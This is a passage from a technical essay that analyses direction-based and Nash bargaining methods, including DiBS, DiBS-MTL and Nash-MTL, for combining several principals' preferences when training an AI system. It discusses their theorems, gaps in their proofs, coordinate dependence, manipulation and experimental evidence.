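These results assume that answers are either correct or wrong at a fixed rate below one half, in which case repeating each question and taking the majority answer corrects the errors. But the mediator asks about nearly identical options, which people find hard to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the answers approach coin flips as the options get closer. For this case, Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, test many random directions, reverse those judged worse, and average the results. The average estimates the gradient multiplied by an unknown constant that depends on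 how noisy the answers are. DiBS needs only the direction of this estimate. Halving the error takes 8 or 16 times as many comparisons, depending on how smooth the cost function is, and Chen and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve on this. With exact answers, halving the error only adds a fixed number of comparisons.

A worse problem arises when each answer concerns one randomly chosen prompt, as when a labeller compares two language models by their responses to the same question. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a system has one adjustable parameter z, and two prompts are equally common. If the costs on the two prompts are 3z and −z, the average cost is z, and the principal wants z to be lower. If they are z and −3z, the average is −z, and the principal wants z to be higher. The principal's exact comparisons on each prompt are the same in both cases, so no number of them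 can reveal even the direction in which to change z. Bradley–Terry answers can reveal it if the noise is the same on both prompts, but this condition can fail because some prompts are harder to judge than others.

### From directions to a compromise

Once the mediator has everyone's direction, the simplest procedure is to add the directions, take a small step along the sum, and repeat. This fails in the example where the clinic and the association choose a level of detail between 0 and 1. At every level in between, the clinic's direction is −1 and the association's is +1, so the sum is zero and the process stops wherever it starts. If the developer's current model has a level of 0.9, the agreement is 0.9.

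Gupta and colleagues call this unfair, but they also show that the plain sum has several desirable properties. It stops only at Pareto stationary points, where some weighted average of the parties' gradients is zero and no small step helps everyone. It is unaffected by monotone transformations, and it treats the parties alike. A rule can evidently have all these properties without finding a compromise. Gupta and colleagues note that two earlier direction-based procedures have the same defect, because they look for steps that help both parties, and here there are none.

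Adding a third principal would get the process moving, but the result would not be balanced. Suppose three principals have favourites at 0, 0.1 and 1. Between 0.1 and 1, two directions point down and one points up, so the process moves towards 0.1. It would end there even if the highest favourite were at 10 instead of 1.

The directions all have length 1, so they don't show how much a party has already conceded. Gupta and colleagues measure this by the distance from the current option to the party's favourite. The DiBS update is

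xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ · Σᵢ ‖xₖ − x*ᵢ‖ · Oᵢ(xₖ),

where x*ᵢ is party i's favourite, Oᵢ is its direction oracle and αₖ is the step size. Each party therefore pulls in its preferred direction with a strength equal to its distance from its favourite.

Starting from 0.9, the clinic pulls the level down with strength 0.9 and the association pulls it up with strength 0.1. With a step size of 0.25, the level falls to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55, and approaches 0.5. The sequence is the same whether the clinic's cost function is x² or x⁴, but switching from x² to x⁴ moves the Nash solution from 0.5 to 0.596. With the three principals on a line, DiBS stops at the average of their favourites, about 0.37.

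DiBS uses these distances where the Nash solution uses the parties' gains, so the mediator never needs a utility value.

### The theorems and their proofs

Gupta and colleagues assume that the option space is convex, that all Pareto optimal options lie in its interior, and that each cost is convex and twice differentiable. They prove in Proposition 1 that, under these assumptions, no algorithm using only direction oracles can find the Nash solution in every problem. The same is true of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The proof transforms one party's cost, as in the change from x² to x⁴. The oracle's answers stay the same, so a deterministic algorithm must return the same option, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions change.

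Theorem 1 says that DiBS can stop only where the parties' pulls cancel, and that any such point is Pareto stationary. The weights in the definition of Pareto stationarity are each party's distance from its favourite point divided by the length of its gradient, rescaled to add up to 1. If the costs are strictly convex, every Pareto stationary point is also Pareto optimal. To show that a stopping point exists, Gupta and colleagues argue that the pulls keep the process inside a large ball, then apply Brouwer's theorem that any continuous map from a ball to itself leaves some point fixed.

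For convergence they add two assumptions. Each cost must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction at least as much as some fixed parabola, and smooth, meaning its gradient changes at a limited rate. Smoothness rules out sudden jumps in the pull. A party's direction can still reverse abruptly near its favourite, but the distance that multiplies it is close to zero there.

The DiBS paper first analyses a version of the method that moves continuously, and argues that the total pull keeps shrinking until it reaches zero. This argument requires that when the option moves a little, the change in each party's pull partly opposes the move. The paper checks this for moves along the party's gradient and moves at right angles to it, but not for moves that combine the two, where the condition can fail. If a party's cost is a² + 100b², which is smooth and strongly convex, moving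 from (1, 1) to (1.02, 0.99) changes its pull slightly in favour of the move. The convergence result may still be true, but this argument doesn't establish it.

The last part of the proof extends the argument from continuous motion to separate steps. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first condition lets the process cover any distance, and the second makes the errors from taking finite steps shrink to zero.

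Any convergence guarantee for DiBS that assumes smooth, strongly convex costs also covers a party whose ordering fits such a cost, even if its reward model has a different shape. For example, the cost x⁴ isn't strongly convex, because it is too flat near 0, but DiBS takes exactly the same steps for it as for x², which is strongly convex.

A follow-up paper, *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (Murthy, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), drops the convexity assumption, mainly to cover neural networks. Its weaker conclusion is that some subsequence of the options DiBS visits converges to a Pareto stationary point. This proof also has a gap, because it assumes a fixed limit on how many steps the process takes to return to the neighbourhood of a point after leaving it. No such limit exists, since covering the same distance takes more and more steps as the steps shrink towards zero.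 The proof therefore doesn't rule out a process that circles forever without approaching a stationary point.

Theorem 2 lists the bargaining axioms that DiBS satisfies. Pareto stationarity follows from Theorem 1. Invariance holds because an increasing transformation changes neither a party's directions nor its favourite, and DiBS uses nothing else about the party. Symmetry here means that the order in which the mediator lists the parties does not matter, which is clear from the sum in the update. Gupta and colleagues claim the fourth axiom, contraction independence, for problems in which DiBS has only one possible stopping point.

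### Removing a favourite option

Suppose the level of detail can range from −1 to 2, so that the favourites at 0 and 1 lie in the interior, as the assumptions require. DiBS picks 0.5. Now the developer rules out every level above 0.6. The old agreement is still available, so contraction independence requires the parties to keep it. But the association's favourite among the remaining options is 0.6, so DiBS instead picks 0.3, halfway between 0 and 0.6, where the two pulls balance.

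DiBS has one stopping point before the cut and one after it, so the condition in Theorem 2 holds, but the axiom still fails. The proof shows only that DiBS converges to its single stopping point, and does not account for that point moving when a favourite is removed. The cut moves DiBS further than it moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which drops only to 0.435.

The claim is correct if the cut leaves every party's favourite in place, because the distances and directions then stay the same. The interior assumption guarantees this if it also applies to the smaller option space and the costs are strictly convex. The gradient of a party's cost is zero at a favourite in the interior of the smaller space, so that point must have been the favourite in the larger space too. In the example, the new favourite of 0.6 lies on the edge, which violates the assumption.

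A mediator could also keep measuring the association's distance from 1 after that level becomes unavailable, and the agreement would then stay at 0.5. This would be a different rule, because Gupta and colleagues define a favourite as the best option in the option space. The choice between the two rules would matter in practice, since a developer's restrictions on a model's output are likely to remove extreme options, which are often somebody's favourites.

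### The formation and portfolio experiments

In Gupta and colleagues' first experiment, ten simulated agents take up positions in a 10-by-10 square. An option is an arrangement of all ten agents, so it has 20 coordinates. The odd-numbered agents form one group and the even-numbered agents another. Every agent wants to be near the centre, about 0.55 from members of its own group and about 2.75 from members of the other. The agents start on a circle of radius 3. DiBS receives only directions, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions receive the full costs.

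All three methods produce reasonable formations. Gupta and colleagues then square the odd agents' costs, keeping the minus signs so that each agent's ordering does not change. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky formations shift strongly in favour of the odd agents, while the DiBS formation remains balanced.

Most of this follows from the formulas. Every agent's cost is negative and its disagreement cost is zero, so squaring the cost squares the agent's gain. In the Nash product, that has the same effect as giving each odd agent twice the weight of an even one. The stability of DiBS follows from the chain rule. The experiment is more informative about convergence, because DiBS converged even though the costs aren't convex. But this was shown for only one set of preferences and one starting formation, and Gupta and colleagues judge fairness from plots of the positions, without a numerical measure.

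The second experiment tests directions estimated from comparisons. Ten simulated investors share a portfolio of 5, 10, 20 or 50 stocks. Each investor's cost is the portfolio's variance minus a multiple of its expected return. The investors differ in how much they value return and in how much price history they use to estimate risk and return, from five days to eight years. For each number of stocks, Gupta and colleagues sample 100 scenarios. They allow 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 comparisons for each estimate of an investor's direction.

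The error is the distance between the resulting portfolio and the one that DiBS finds with exact directions, divided by the starting portfolio's distance from that same target. An error of 1 means the process ended no closer than it began. The error falls with more comparisons and rises with more stocks. Its median stays below 1 even when each estimate uses far fewer comparisons than there are stocks, so the process usually makes some progress even with very poor estimates.

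DiBS can still require many comparisons, because it takes up to 1,000 steps and needs a new estimate from each of the ten investors at every step. That can mean 10,000 answers with one comparison per estimate, or 100 million with 10,000 comparisons per estimate. These answers take almost no effort to compute from formulas, but much more to collect from people.

The theorems also don't cover the portfolios. The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1, so an investor's favourite may well lie on the edge of the option space. If the prices are daily, five days of returns on 50 stocks are too few to give a strongly convex cost function.

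Neither experiment involves people, noisy answers or reward models learned from human choices. The portfolio experiment compares DiBS only with a more accurate version of itself, so it shows how well the mediator can approximate the DiBS agreement, but not whether the investors would find that agreement fair.

### Why Shapley's theorem does not apply

Shapley's theorem for two parties does not cover DiBS. The theorem applies only to solutions that depend on just the feasible utilities and the disagreement point, and DiBS also depends on which option produces which utilities.

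In the example that illustrated the theorem, DiBS picks a level of detail of 0.5 under both the original and the transformed utilities. The resulting utilities are (0.5, 0.5) in the original case and (0.25, 0.75) in the transformed one. DiBS can choose the same level in both cases because it uses the scale of detail, and a different scale could lead to a different agreement.

DiBS therefore violates symmetry in Nash's sense. The feasible utilities in the second version are symmetric between the parties, so Nash's axiom requires equal utilities, but DiBS gives 0.25 and 0.75. The symmetry condition in Theorem 2 is weaker and only rules out favouring a party because of its place in the list.

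The rule also ignores the disagreement point. Suppose the clinic's cost is x² and its cost from disagreement is only 0.1, so it prefers no agreement to any level above about 0.316. DiBS still picks 0.5, where the clinic's cost is 0.25. If the mediator first removed the levels that either party finds worse than disagreement, the association's favourite would be about 0.316 and DiBS would pick about 0.158, even though the clinic would accept 0.316 and the association would prefer it.

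## What direction-based bargaining compares instead of utility

DiBS has no utilities to compare, so it compares the parties' distances from their favourite options. The fairness of the result therefore depends on whether equal distances amount to equal concessions.

### The average of the favourites

Suppose the options lie on a line, and each party likes an option less the further it lies to either side of its favourite. The party's preferred direction always points at its favourite, so its pull (direction multiplied by distance to the favourite) is x* − x, where x* is the favourite and x is the current option. With n parties, the pulls add up to n times the gap between x and the average of the favourites, so they cancel only when x equals that average.

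On a line, DiBS depends only on the parties' favourite points. Suppose the association regards every level of detail below 0.6 as a danger to patients, while the clinic hardly minds any level up to 0.6. Their favourites are still 1 and 0, so DiBS still picks 0.5.

In several dimensions, DiBS also picks the average of the parties' favourites if each party cares only about straight-line distance from its own. Each pull is again x* − x, now as a vector. The average also minimises the sum of squared distances to the favourites, so DiBS makes the same choice as a developer who sets each party's utility to minus its squared distance and adds the utilities with equal weights. This sum again counts a unit of distance the same for everyone.

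DiBS takes into account that parties may care more about some coordinates than others. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a is the excess detail and b the excess length of warnings, measured from the clinic's favourite values, and the clinic's loss is a² + 4b². Suppose the association's favourite is (1, 1) and it cares only about distance. The average of the favourites is (0.5, 0.5), but DiBS stops at (2/3, 1/3), where the clinic's pull of (−1/3, −2/3) cancels the association's pull of (1/3, 2/3). Compared with the average, the clinic concedes more on detail and less on warnings, which matter more to it.

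The same point minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, with the association's squared distance weighted twice as heavily as the clinic's loss. Doubling the clinic's loss function would not change the agreement, but the implied ratio of weights would become four to one. Like the Nash solution, DiBS implies an exchange rate between utilities, but it derives the rate from distances instead of gains.

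### Tokens and log-tokens

Suppose one principal wants answers of 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and another wants 1,000. If the developer measures length in tokens, DiBS picks the average, 550. If the developer uses the base-10 logarithm of length, DiBS averages 2 and 3 and picks 10^2.5, or about 316 tokens. If the developer uses the reciprocal of length, because it reflects how many answers fit into a fixed token budget, DiBS picks about 182. Neither principal's preferences change across the three cases.

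Each result is a halfway point between the two favourites. At 550 tokens, each principal has conceded 450 tokens. At 316, each has accepted an answer that differs from its favourite by a factor of about 3.2. The developer can justify any length between 100 and 1,000 by stretching the coordinate until that length lies in the middle. For two parties on a line, the orderings therefore establish only that the agreement should lie between the favourites, and the choice of coordinate determines where.

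On a line, DiBS picks the same length whether it is measured in tokens or thousands of tokens. With two or more coordinates, changing the unit of one coordinate can change the agreement. If the developer in the previous example measures warnings in units half as large, so that the association's favourite becomes (1, 2), the agreement moves from (2/3, 1/3) to about (0.76, 0.44) in the original units, which is closer to the association's favourite in both coordinates.

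Gupta and colleagues argue for measuring in option space because it is "shared uniformly by all agents", whereas each party's cost may have its own distortion. This has the advantage that a principal can't secretly stretch its own scale, and everyone can see the coordinate and object to it. But the same distance along a shared coordinate can matter more to one principal than to another. The log scale, for instance, applies to both principals and still favours the one who wants short answers.

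One could instead look for a rule that doesn't depend on the coordinate. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, show how few such rules there are. Averages can't even compare groups consistently. The average of 3 and 5 is below the average of 1 and 8, but relabelling only 3 as 4 and 5 as 7 reverses the comparison. On a scale without endpoints, a rule that treats its inputs alike, never falls when an input rises, and gives matching results under every increasing change of scale must always return the input at one fixed rank, such as the smallest or second smallest. With three principals this permits the median, but with two it permits only the smaller or the larger favourite, here 100 or 1,000 tokens, and no compromise between them.

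### Naming an extreme favourite

Averages are also easy to manipulate. If the principal who wants 1,000 tokens claims to want 1,900, the average with the other principal's 100 is 1,000, which is what it actually wants. If the mediator infers favourites from comparisons, the principal can get the same result by answering every question as if its favourite were 1,900. Under the Nash solution, a party can gain by bending its utility curve. DiBS prevents this, but here a party can still gain by moving the top of the curve.

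The other principal can respond by asking for 0 tokens. If the system allows at most 1,200 tokens, the first principal's best reply is to ask for 1,200, and the result is 600. If the limit is 4,000, it can ask for 2,000 and get the 1,000 it wants. In general, when both exaggerate optimally, the result is the median of three lengths, namely the two principals' true favourites and half the maximum. A technical limit that neither principal cares about may therefore determine the agreed length.

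A principal can have an extreme favourite without misreporting it. Its reward model's score may keep rising as responses get longer, even past the longest response that labellers saw. The maximum then lies wherever the developer stops searching, and DiBS gives that principal a stronger pull for no good reason.

The median resists exaggeration, as the following table shows for three principals, the third of whom really wants 1,000 tokens.

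| Stated favourites | Average in tokens | Average in log-tokens | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 300 and 1,000 | 467 | 311 | 300 |
| 100, 300 and 10,000 | 3,467 | 669 | 300 |

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, considers rules that use only each voter's favourite point on a line, when every voter likes options less the further they lie from that favourite in either direction. If such a rule treats voters alike, is efficient and never rewards lying, it selects the median of the voters' favourites and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters. A principal whose favourite is above the median can change the median only by naming something below it, which moves the result further from that favourite.

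For two principals, this means one fixed ballot. If the developer sets it at 400 tokens, favourite lengths of 100 and 1,000 tokens give a result of 400, while favourites of 600 and 1,000 give 600. Neither principal can gain by exaggerating, and measuring length in log-tokens instead of tokens doesn't change the result. But the developer has to choose the ballot, and when the principals' favourites lie on either side of it, that ballot is the outcome.

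The plain sum of directions, which Gupta and colleagues reject as unfair, is a rule of this kind. With three parties on a line, it ends at the median of their favourite points. With two, the starting point acts as the fixed ballot. Multiplying each direction by a distance makes the agreement independent of the starting point, but it also makes the agreement depend on the coordinates and rewards parties for exaggerating.

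The median can ignore a minority. If two principals want 100 tokens and a third wants 1,000, the median is 100, which makes no concession to the third, whereas the average is 400. The median is also hard to extend beyond one dimension. Moulin's paper left the two-dimensional case open. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) covers several dimensions when preferences are separable, meaning that what a party wants on one coordinate doesn't depend on the others. The obvious rule in that case, taking the median on each coordinate, can produce a result that every party likes less than some alternative. Suppose each of three principals wants a different feature at full strength (dosing tables, warnings or links to pharmacies) and the other two absent, and cares only about distance from that favourite. For each feature, two of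 the three principals want zero, so the median answer contains none of the features and is at a distance of 1 from each favourite. DiBS instead includes all three at a third of full strength, which reduces each distance to 0.82.

### Quantities of goods as the common measure

Economists who study fair division often compare what people receive instead of how much utility they get from it, and some consider this an improvement. John Roemer argued that bargaining theory discards too much information by describing options only by their utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* illustrates the objection with a prize that only one of two parties can win. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both prescribe a fair coin toss, both when each party would win one dollar and when the first would win one dollar and the second ten. Times Higher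 Education's *Justice for the symbolically inclined*, a review of a book by Roemer, gives a starker version, in which one party could win a silver dollar and the other a Rolls-Royce. Roemer thinks it obvious that the party who could win only the dollar should have a much better chance of winning.

*Equality of Resources and Equality* (1986), a reply to Roemer, argues that the axioms' reliance on welfare is less extreme than Roemer suggests. The example is still a problem for anyone who thinks the sizes of the prizes matter, because two scale-free utilities cannot represent those sizes.

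DiBS uses facts about the options but does no better against Roemer's objection. The objection is about how much each party gets, while DiBS measures how far each party is from what it wants. If the option is the first party's probability of winning, the favourites are 1 and 0, and DiBS picks 0.5. If each option is instead described by both parties' expected winnings, the favourites are (1, 0) and (0, 10), and the midpoint, (0.5, 5), still means tossing a fair coin. Equalising expected winnings would require giving the first party a 10 in 11 chance of winning.

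Knowing the quantities also doesn't settle how to use them. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) considers two people bargaining over an item worth $100 to one and $50 to the other, and finds it reasonable to give it to the person who values it more. A scale-free rule has to treat this case like one in which both value the item at $50. With the one-dollar and ten-dollar prizes, the same reasoning would always let the second party win, since that creates the most value, whereas Roemer's intuition favours the first party. Both arguments rely on dollar amounts, but the first is for maximising the total and Roemer's is for evening out the shares.

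*Egalitarian Equivalent Allocations* (Pazner and Schmeidler, 1978) offers a way to compare shares that contain different goods. An allocation is egalitarian-equivalent if everyone is indifferent between their own share and the same reference bundle. Suppose the clinic and the association must divide 12 hours of a doctor's time and 12 hours of an editor's. The clinic is always indifferent between one doctor hour and two editor hours, and the association is always indifferent between one editor hour and two doctor hours. If the clinic gets all the doctor's time and the association all the editor's, each is indifferent between its share and 8 hours of both. The allocation is efficient, and it is fair in the sense that each party finds its share as good as two thirds of all the hours.

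This test uses only indifference, so no monotone transformation of anyone's utility can affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it avoids Arrow's theorem by ranking two allocations partly on how people view them relative to other allocations, which Arrow's independence condition forbids. The abstract of *The Pazner-Schmeidler Social Ordering* likewise attributes this to the shape of people's indifference curves. DiBS also uses this kind of information when it lets the clinic hold out on warnings.

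However, the division depends on which reference bundle is chosen. If the bundle contains only doctor hours, the clinic values its share above at 12 doctor hours, and the association values its own at 24. To equalise these values, the association must give the clinic 4.8 editor hours, after which each values its share at 14.4 doctor hours. The clinic is entitled to more under this bundle because measuring shares in the good it values most makes it look worse off.

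Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet developed an alternative, the Walrasian criterion, based on the idea of a competitive market in which everyone has the same budget. *Two Criteria for Social Decisions* (Fleurbaey, 2004) traces both criteria to variants of one fairness condition, under which one allocation is better than another if everyone's bundle in the first contains more than the average bundle in the second. That condition explicitly uses quantities of goods as its common measure.

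The measure can also differ from person to person. In *The Proportional Ordinal Shapley Solution for Pure Exchange Economies*, Pérez-Castrillo and Sun measure each trader's gain in multiples of what that trader owned at the start. In one of their examples, two traders each own 4 units of each of two goods. They prefer different goods, and each values a unit of the preferred good four times as highly as a unit of the other. After trade, each has 8 units of its preferred good, which it values as much as 1.6 times its starting bundle. Because the rule respects prior ownership, a trader who starts with nothing receives nothing. The rule has no obvious counterpart for principals who share an AI system, because none of them owns any of the responses beforehand.

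### When a distance means something

Distances plausibly matter morally when the coordinate measures something the parties have similar claims to, such as money or time. If long answers are bad because they take up readers' time, and reading time is proportional to length, then a 550-token answer takes an amount of time halfway between what the two principals want. An extra minute may still matter more to some readers than others, but the developer can defend equal concessions in minutes as fair without claiming that those minutes are equally valuable. Using log-tokens would need a different justification, perhaps that people notice proportional changes in length.

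Distances between portfolio shares, which Gupta and colleagues use in their second experiment, are only partly meaningful. A tenth of the portfolio is a definite amount of money, but moving the whole portfolio from one index fund to a nearly identical one covers the same straight-line distance, √2, as moving it from the index fund into cash. DiBS therefore treats two investors who want the two index funds as being as far apart as an investor who wants an index fund and one who wants cash, even though the first two hardly disagree.

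Distances between network weights have no such meaning, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a toy network multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂, so only their product affects the output. The clinic wants a product of 1 and the association wants a product of 4. If the mediator records their favourites as (1, 1) and (2, 2) and starts with two equal weights between 1 and 2, DiBS stops at (1.5, 1.5), where the product is 2.25. Now suppose the mediator instead records the association's favourite as (−2, −2), which gives the same output as (2, 2). Throughout that range, the association's recorded favourite is now further away than the clinic's, so the association's pull is always stronger and the product settles at 4, exactly what the association wants.

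When Murthy and colleagues apply DiBS to neural networks, they avoid measuring distances between sets of weights that are far apart. In each round, they place every task's preferred weights at the same fixed distance from the current weights. All the tasks' pulls are therefore equal at the start of the round, and the distances no longer show which task has conceded more.

### Measuring distance between policies

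A possible repair is to measure a change in the weights by how much it changes the policy, and the standard tool for this is the Fisher information metric. Let θ be the weights and π(y) the probability of response y. The Fisher matrix F is the average of ∇θ log π(y)·∇θ log π(y)ᵀ over responses drawn from the policy. The squared length of a small change dθ is dθᵀF dθ. This is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a common measure of how far a model has drifted during training.

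To use this metric in DiBS, a developer would replace the gradient of each party's cost, ∇ℓ, with F⁻¹∇ℓ, divide it by its Fisher length, and multiply it by the Fisher distance to the party's favourite policy. The rule stays ordinally invariant, because it still divides out the gradient's length. The pair of minus signs in the toy network would no longer matter either, because two sets of weights that give the same policy are at a distance of zero. (Gupta and colleagues' convergence proof assumes ordinary distances, so it would not carry over automatically.)

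Suppose the clinic wants the assistant to give the full answer 1% of the time and the referral otherwise, while the association wants the full answer 50% of the time. If the developer describes policies by the probability of the full answer, ordinary DiBS picks 25.5%. If the developer uses log-odds, which are closer to the numbers a language model calculates internally, DiBS picks 9.1%. If distances are measured in the Fisher metric, where a small change dp in a probability p has length dp/√(p(1 − p)), DiBS picks 18.4% whichever description the developer uses.

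So the metric removes the dependence on parameters. Nikolai Chentsov proved that, for a finite set of outcomes, it is the only metric, apart from an overall scale, that stays the same when the outcomes are re-described without losing statistical information. But it measures how easily an observer could tell two policies apart from samples of their output. By this measure, raising the probability of the full answer from 1% to 2% is about four times as large a change as raising it from 50% to 51%. Yet if the full answer might contain a fatal dose, either increase would harm the same number of additional patients.

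The metric also does not depend on what the responses contain. If an assistant always gives the referral, moving 10% of the probability to a reworded referral covers the same distance as moving it to a wrong dose. A policy that always gives the referral is as far from one that always gives the summary as from one that always gives the full answer, although the clinic regards the change to the full answer as a much larger concession. A developer could merge responses that say the same thing, or count some differences as larger than others, but would then have to decide which differences matter and to whom.

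With many prompts, the squared Fisher length is an average over prompts, weighted by how often each occurs. Unless the developer gives it more weight, a question that makes up one in a million prompts therefore adds almost nothing to the length, even if a wrong answer could kill someone.

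## Bargaining over the training steps of a neural network

Distances between sets of network parameters are least meaningful when the sets are far apart. A developer can avoid the largest distances by having the parties bargain over one small training step at a time. Researchers have tried this mainly in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, such as identifying the objects in a photograph and estimating how far away they are. Each task has a loss, a number that measures the network's errors and that training reduces. The bargaining methods treat each loss as a party and each update to the parameters as an agreement. The same methods would apply if each loss measured how badly a policy served one principal.

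### Each update as a Nash bargain

The usual way to train a network on several losses is to add them and follow the gradient of the sum, which lets the loss with the largest gradient dominate. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) introduced Nash-MTL, which replaces the sum with the Nash bargaining solution.

Let gᵢ be the gradient of loss i at the current parameters θ, and let the update change θ to θ − Δθ. If the update is small, loss i falls by about gᵢ·Δθ, and this is party i's gain. The parties may agree on any update up to a fixed small length. If they disagree, the parameters stay where they are and every gain is zero. The Nash solution maximises the sum of the gains' logarithms,

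Σᵢ log(gᵢ·Δθ).

At the maximum, no small change of direction raises this sum, so Δθ must point the same way as Σᵢ gᵢ/(gᵢ·Δθ). The update is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients, in which each loss's weight αᵢ is the reciprocal of its gain. The gains also depend on the weights, so the method must solve for all the weights together. Navon and colleagues write the condition as GᵀGα = 1/α, where the columns of G are the gradients and 1/α is taken elementwise.

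Suppose a network has two parameters, and the clinic's gradient is (1, 0) while the association's is (0, 10). The gradients sum to (1, 10), so a step of length 1 along the sum reduces the clinic's loss by 0.1 and the association's by 9.95. The Nash update points along (1, 1), and a step of the same length reduces the losses by 0.71 and 7.1. Each party gets 71% of the largest reduction it could get from a step of that length.

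For two losses, the Nash direction is the sum of the two gradients, each divided by its length, as Navon and colleagues note. With three or more losses, the angles between the gradients also matter. A loss gets a larger weight if it conflicts with the others and a smaller one if their updates already reduce it.

### Why the exact Nash update is ordinally invariant

If we multiply one gradient gᵢ by a positive number c, the sum of logarithms changes by log c for every possible update, so the best update stays the same. The weight αᵢ becomes αᵢ/c, which cancels the change in gᵢ, so the weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢgᵢ keeps the same length and direction.

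Navon and colleagues describe the Nash update as invariant to the scale of each loss. They consider this invariance the one Nash axiom that isn't natural in multi-task learning, but defend it because without it a single loss can dominate. The exact Nash update, like DiBS, is also unchanged by any smooth increasing transformation of a loss, provided its slope isn't zero at the current loss. Such a transformation only multiplies the loss's gradient by a positive number. For example, replacing a loss by its fourth power multiplies its gradient by 4,000 when the loss is 10, and the exact solution divides that loss's weight by 4,000.

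Murthy and colleagues motivate their alternative by saying that the Nash solution can change under transformations that aren't affine. That is true when the parties bargain over the final outcome, but not when they bargain over a single update. There the gains are linear in the update, and the current parameters are the disagreement point, so only the slope of the transformation at the current loss matters, and a slope is just a change of unit. (O'Neill and colleagues' gradual bargaining is ordinally invariant for the same reason.)

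### DiBS-MTL

Using the original DiBS rule to train a network would require the parameters that minimize each loss, and finding them would mean training a separate network for every task. With nonconvex losses, this training might reach only a local minimum, so the agreement could depend on which minimum it reached.

Murthy and colleagues' adaptation, DiBS-MTL, needs only the gradients. In each round, it places each party's favourite point at a distance ε from the current parameters, in the direction that reduces that party's loss fastest. It then takes T small DiBS steps towards a compromise, holding each party's direction fixed, and uses the total movement as the update.

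The pulls are equal at the start of a round, so if T is 1, the update is

Δθ = η·Σᵢ gᵢ/‖gᵢ‖,

where η is the learning rate, which absorbs ε. This is the plain sum of normalised gradients, which Gupta and colleagues had rejected as unfair in the original DiBS paper. If the level of detail starts at 0.9, one-step DiBS-MTL leaves it there.

Taking more steps per round doesn't help in that example. The two pulls cancel at the first step, so the proposal doesn't move, the distances stay equal and the pulls cancel again at every later step. Murthy and colleagues criticise an earlier method, IMTL-G, for this kind of failure. In their example, two losses are minimised at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and IMTL-G can end at (0, 0.9). They say DiBS would move from there to (0, 0). The original DiBS would do so, but DiBS-MTL would stay at (0, 0.9) for any number of steps.

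With two losses, one-step DiBS-MTL and the exact Nash update always point in the same direction. With three, they can differ, and one-step DiBS-MTL can leave a minority party worse off. Suppose all three gradients have length 1, the clinic's and the insurer's are almost exactly (1, 0), and the association's is (−0.71, 0.71). A one-step DiBS-MTL update of length 1 reduces the clinic's and insurer's losses by about 0.88 each and raises the association's by 0.28. The Nash update of the same length reduces the first two losses by 0.49 each and the association's by 0.27. Taking several DiBS steps per round reduces this problem, because a party's pull grows as the proposal moves away from its favourite.

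Murthy and colleagues state a theorem that some subsequence converges to a Pareto stationary point. Even if the gap in its proof were filled, the theorem wouldn't cover DiBS-MTL, because it assumes that the favourites stay fixed throughout training, and DiBS-MTL picks new ones every round.

Navon and colleagues prove a similar result for the exact Nash update. They also show that if the losses are convex, the whole sequence of iterates converges to a Pareto optimal point. They assume that, except at Pareto stationary points, no gradient is a weighted combination of the others. Two principals with identical losses would violate this assumption, which Murthy and colleagues' theorem doesn't require.

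### What local bargaining gives up

The exact Nash update also leaves the level of detail at 0.9, because no small change there helps both parties. Bargaining over the whole range gives 0.5. Bargaining over one step at a time makes the Nash solution ordinally invariant, but training may stop at the first Pareto stationary point it reaches, which depends on where training began. A language model's training usually begins from the reference policy, so a principal whose wishes that policy already satisfies may keep its advantage.

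The result also depends on how the developer parameterizes the network, because both methods measure the length of an update in parameter space. In the two-parameter example, a Nash step reduced the association's loss by ten times as much as the clinic's. Suppose the developer rewrites the network so that its second parameter is ten times the old one. The association's gradient becomes (0, 1), and a Nash step now reduces both losses equally, even though the network can compute the same functions as before and neither loss has changed. Local bargaining therefore compares the parties by how fast each loss can fall per unit of distance in parameter space, and that unit has no moral significance.

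### Robot tasks with transformed rewards

MT10 is a benchmark in which one policy controls a simulated robot arm on ten tasks, such as opening a window or inserting a peg. In Navon and colleagues' experiments, Nash-MTL completed 91% of the tasks, about the same as separate policies trained for each task (90%).

Murthy and colleagues ran the benchmark again, first with the usual rewards and then with one task's reward transformed. They replaced the reward r with r⁴ (keeping the sign of r) for the reaching task, eʳ for opening the window, or (5 + r)⁴ for inserting the peg. The table gives the share of all ten tasks completed at the best point in training, averaged over ten runs. FAMO adjusts the weights of the losses to speed up whichever task is improving least.

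| Method | Usual rewards | Reaching transformed | Window transformed | Peg transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MTL | **0.970** | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| FAMO | 0.920 | 0.700 | 0.830 | 0.570 |
| One-step DiBS-MTL | 0.890 | **0.850** | **0.920** | **0.700** |
| Plain sum of losses | 0.850 | 0.480 | 0.200 | 0.230 |

With the usual rewards, Nash-MTL scored best of the seven methods tested and one-step DiBS-MTL came fifth. With a transformed reward, one-step DiBS-MTL scored best every time, while Nash-MTL became so unstable that the physics simulator kept reporting out-of-range values. This is good evidence that normalising each gradient makes training more robust to badly scaled rewards.

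It is much weaker evidence about ordinal invariance, because Murthy and colleagues transformed the rewards and not the losses. The learning algorithm they used trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and the critic's loss measures its prediction errors. Transforming the reward changes what the critic has to predict, so the new loss need not be a monotone transformation of the old one, as Murthy and colleagues acknowledge. The invariance argument therefore doesn't apply to either method here. (A related difference arises when a policy produces responses at random.)

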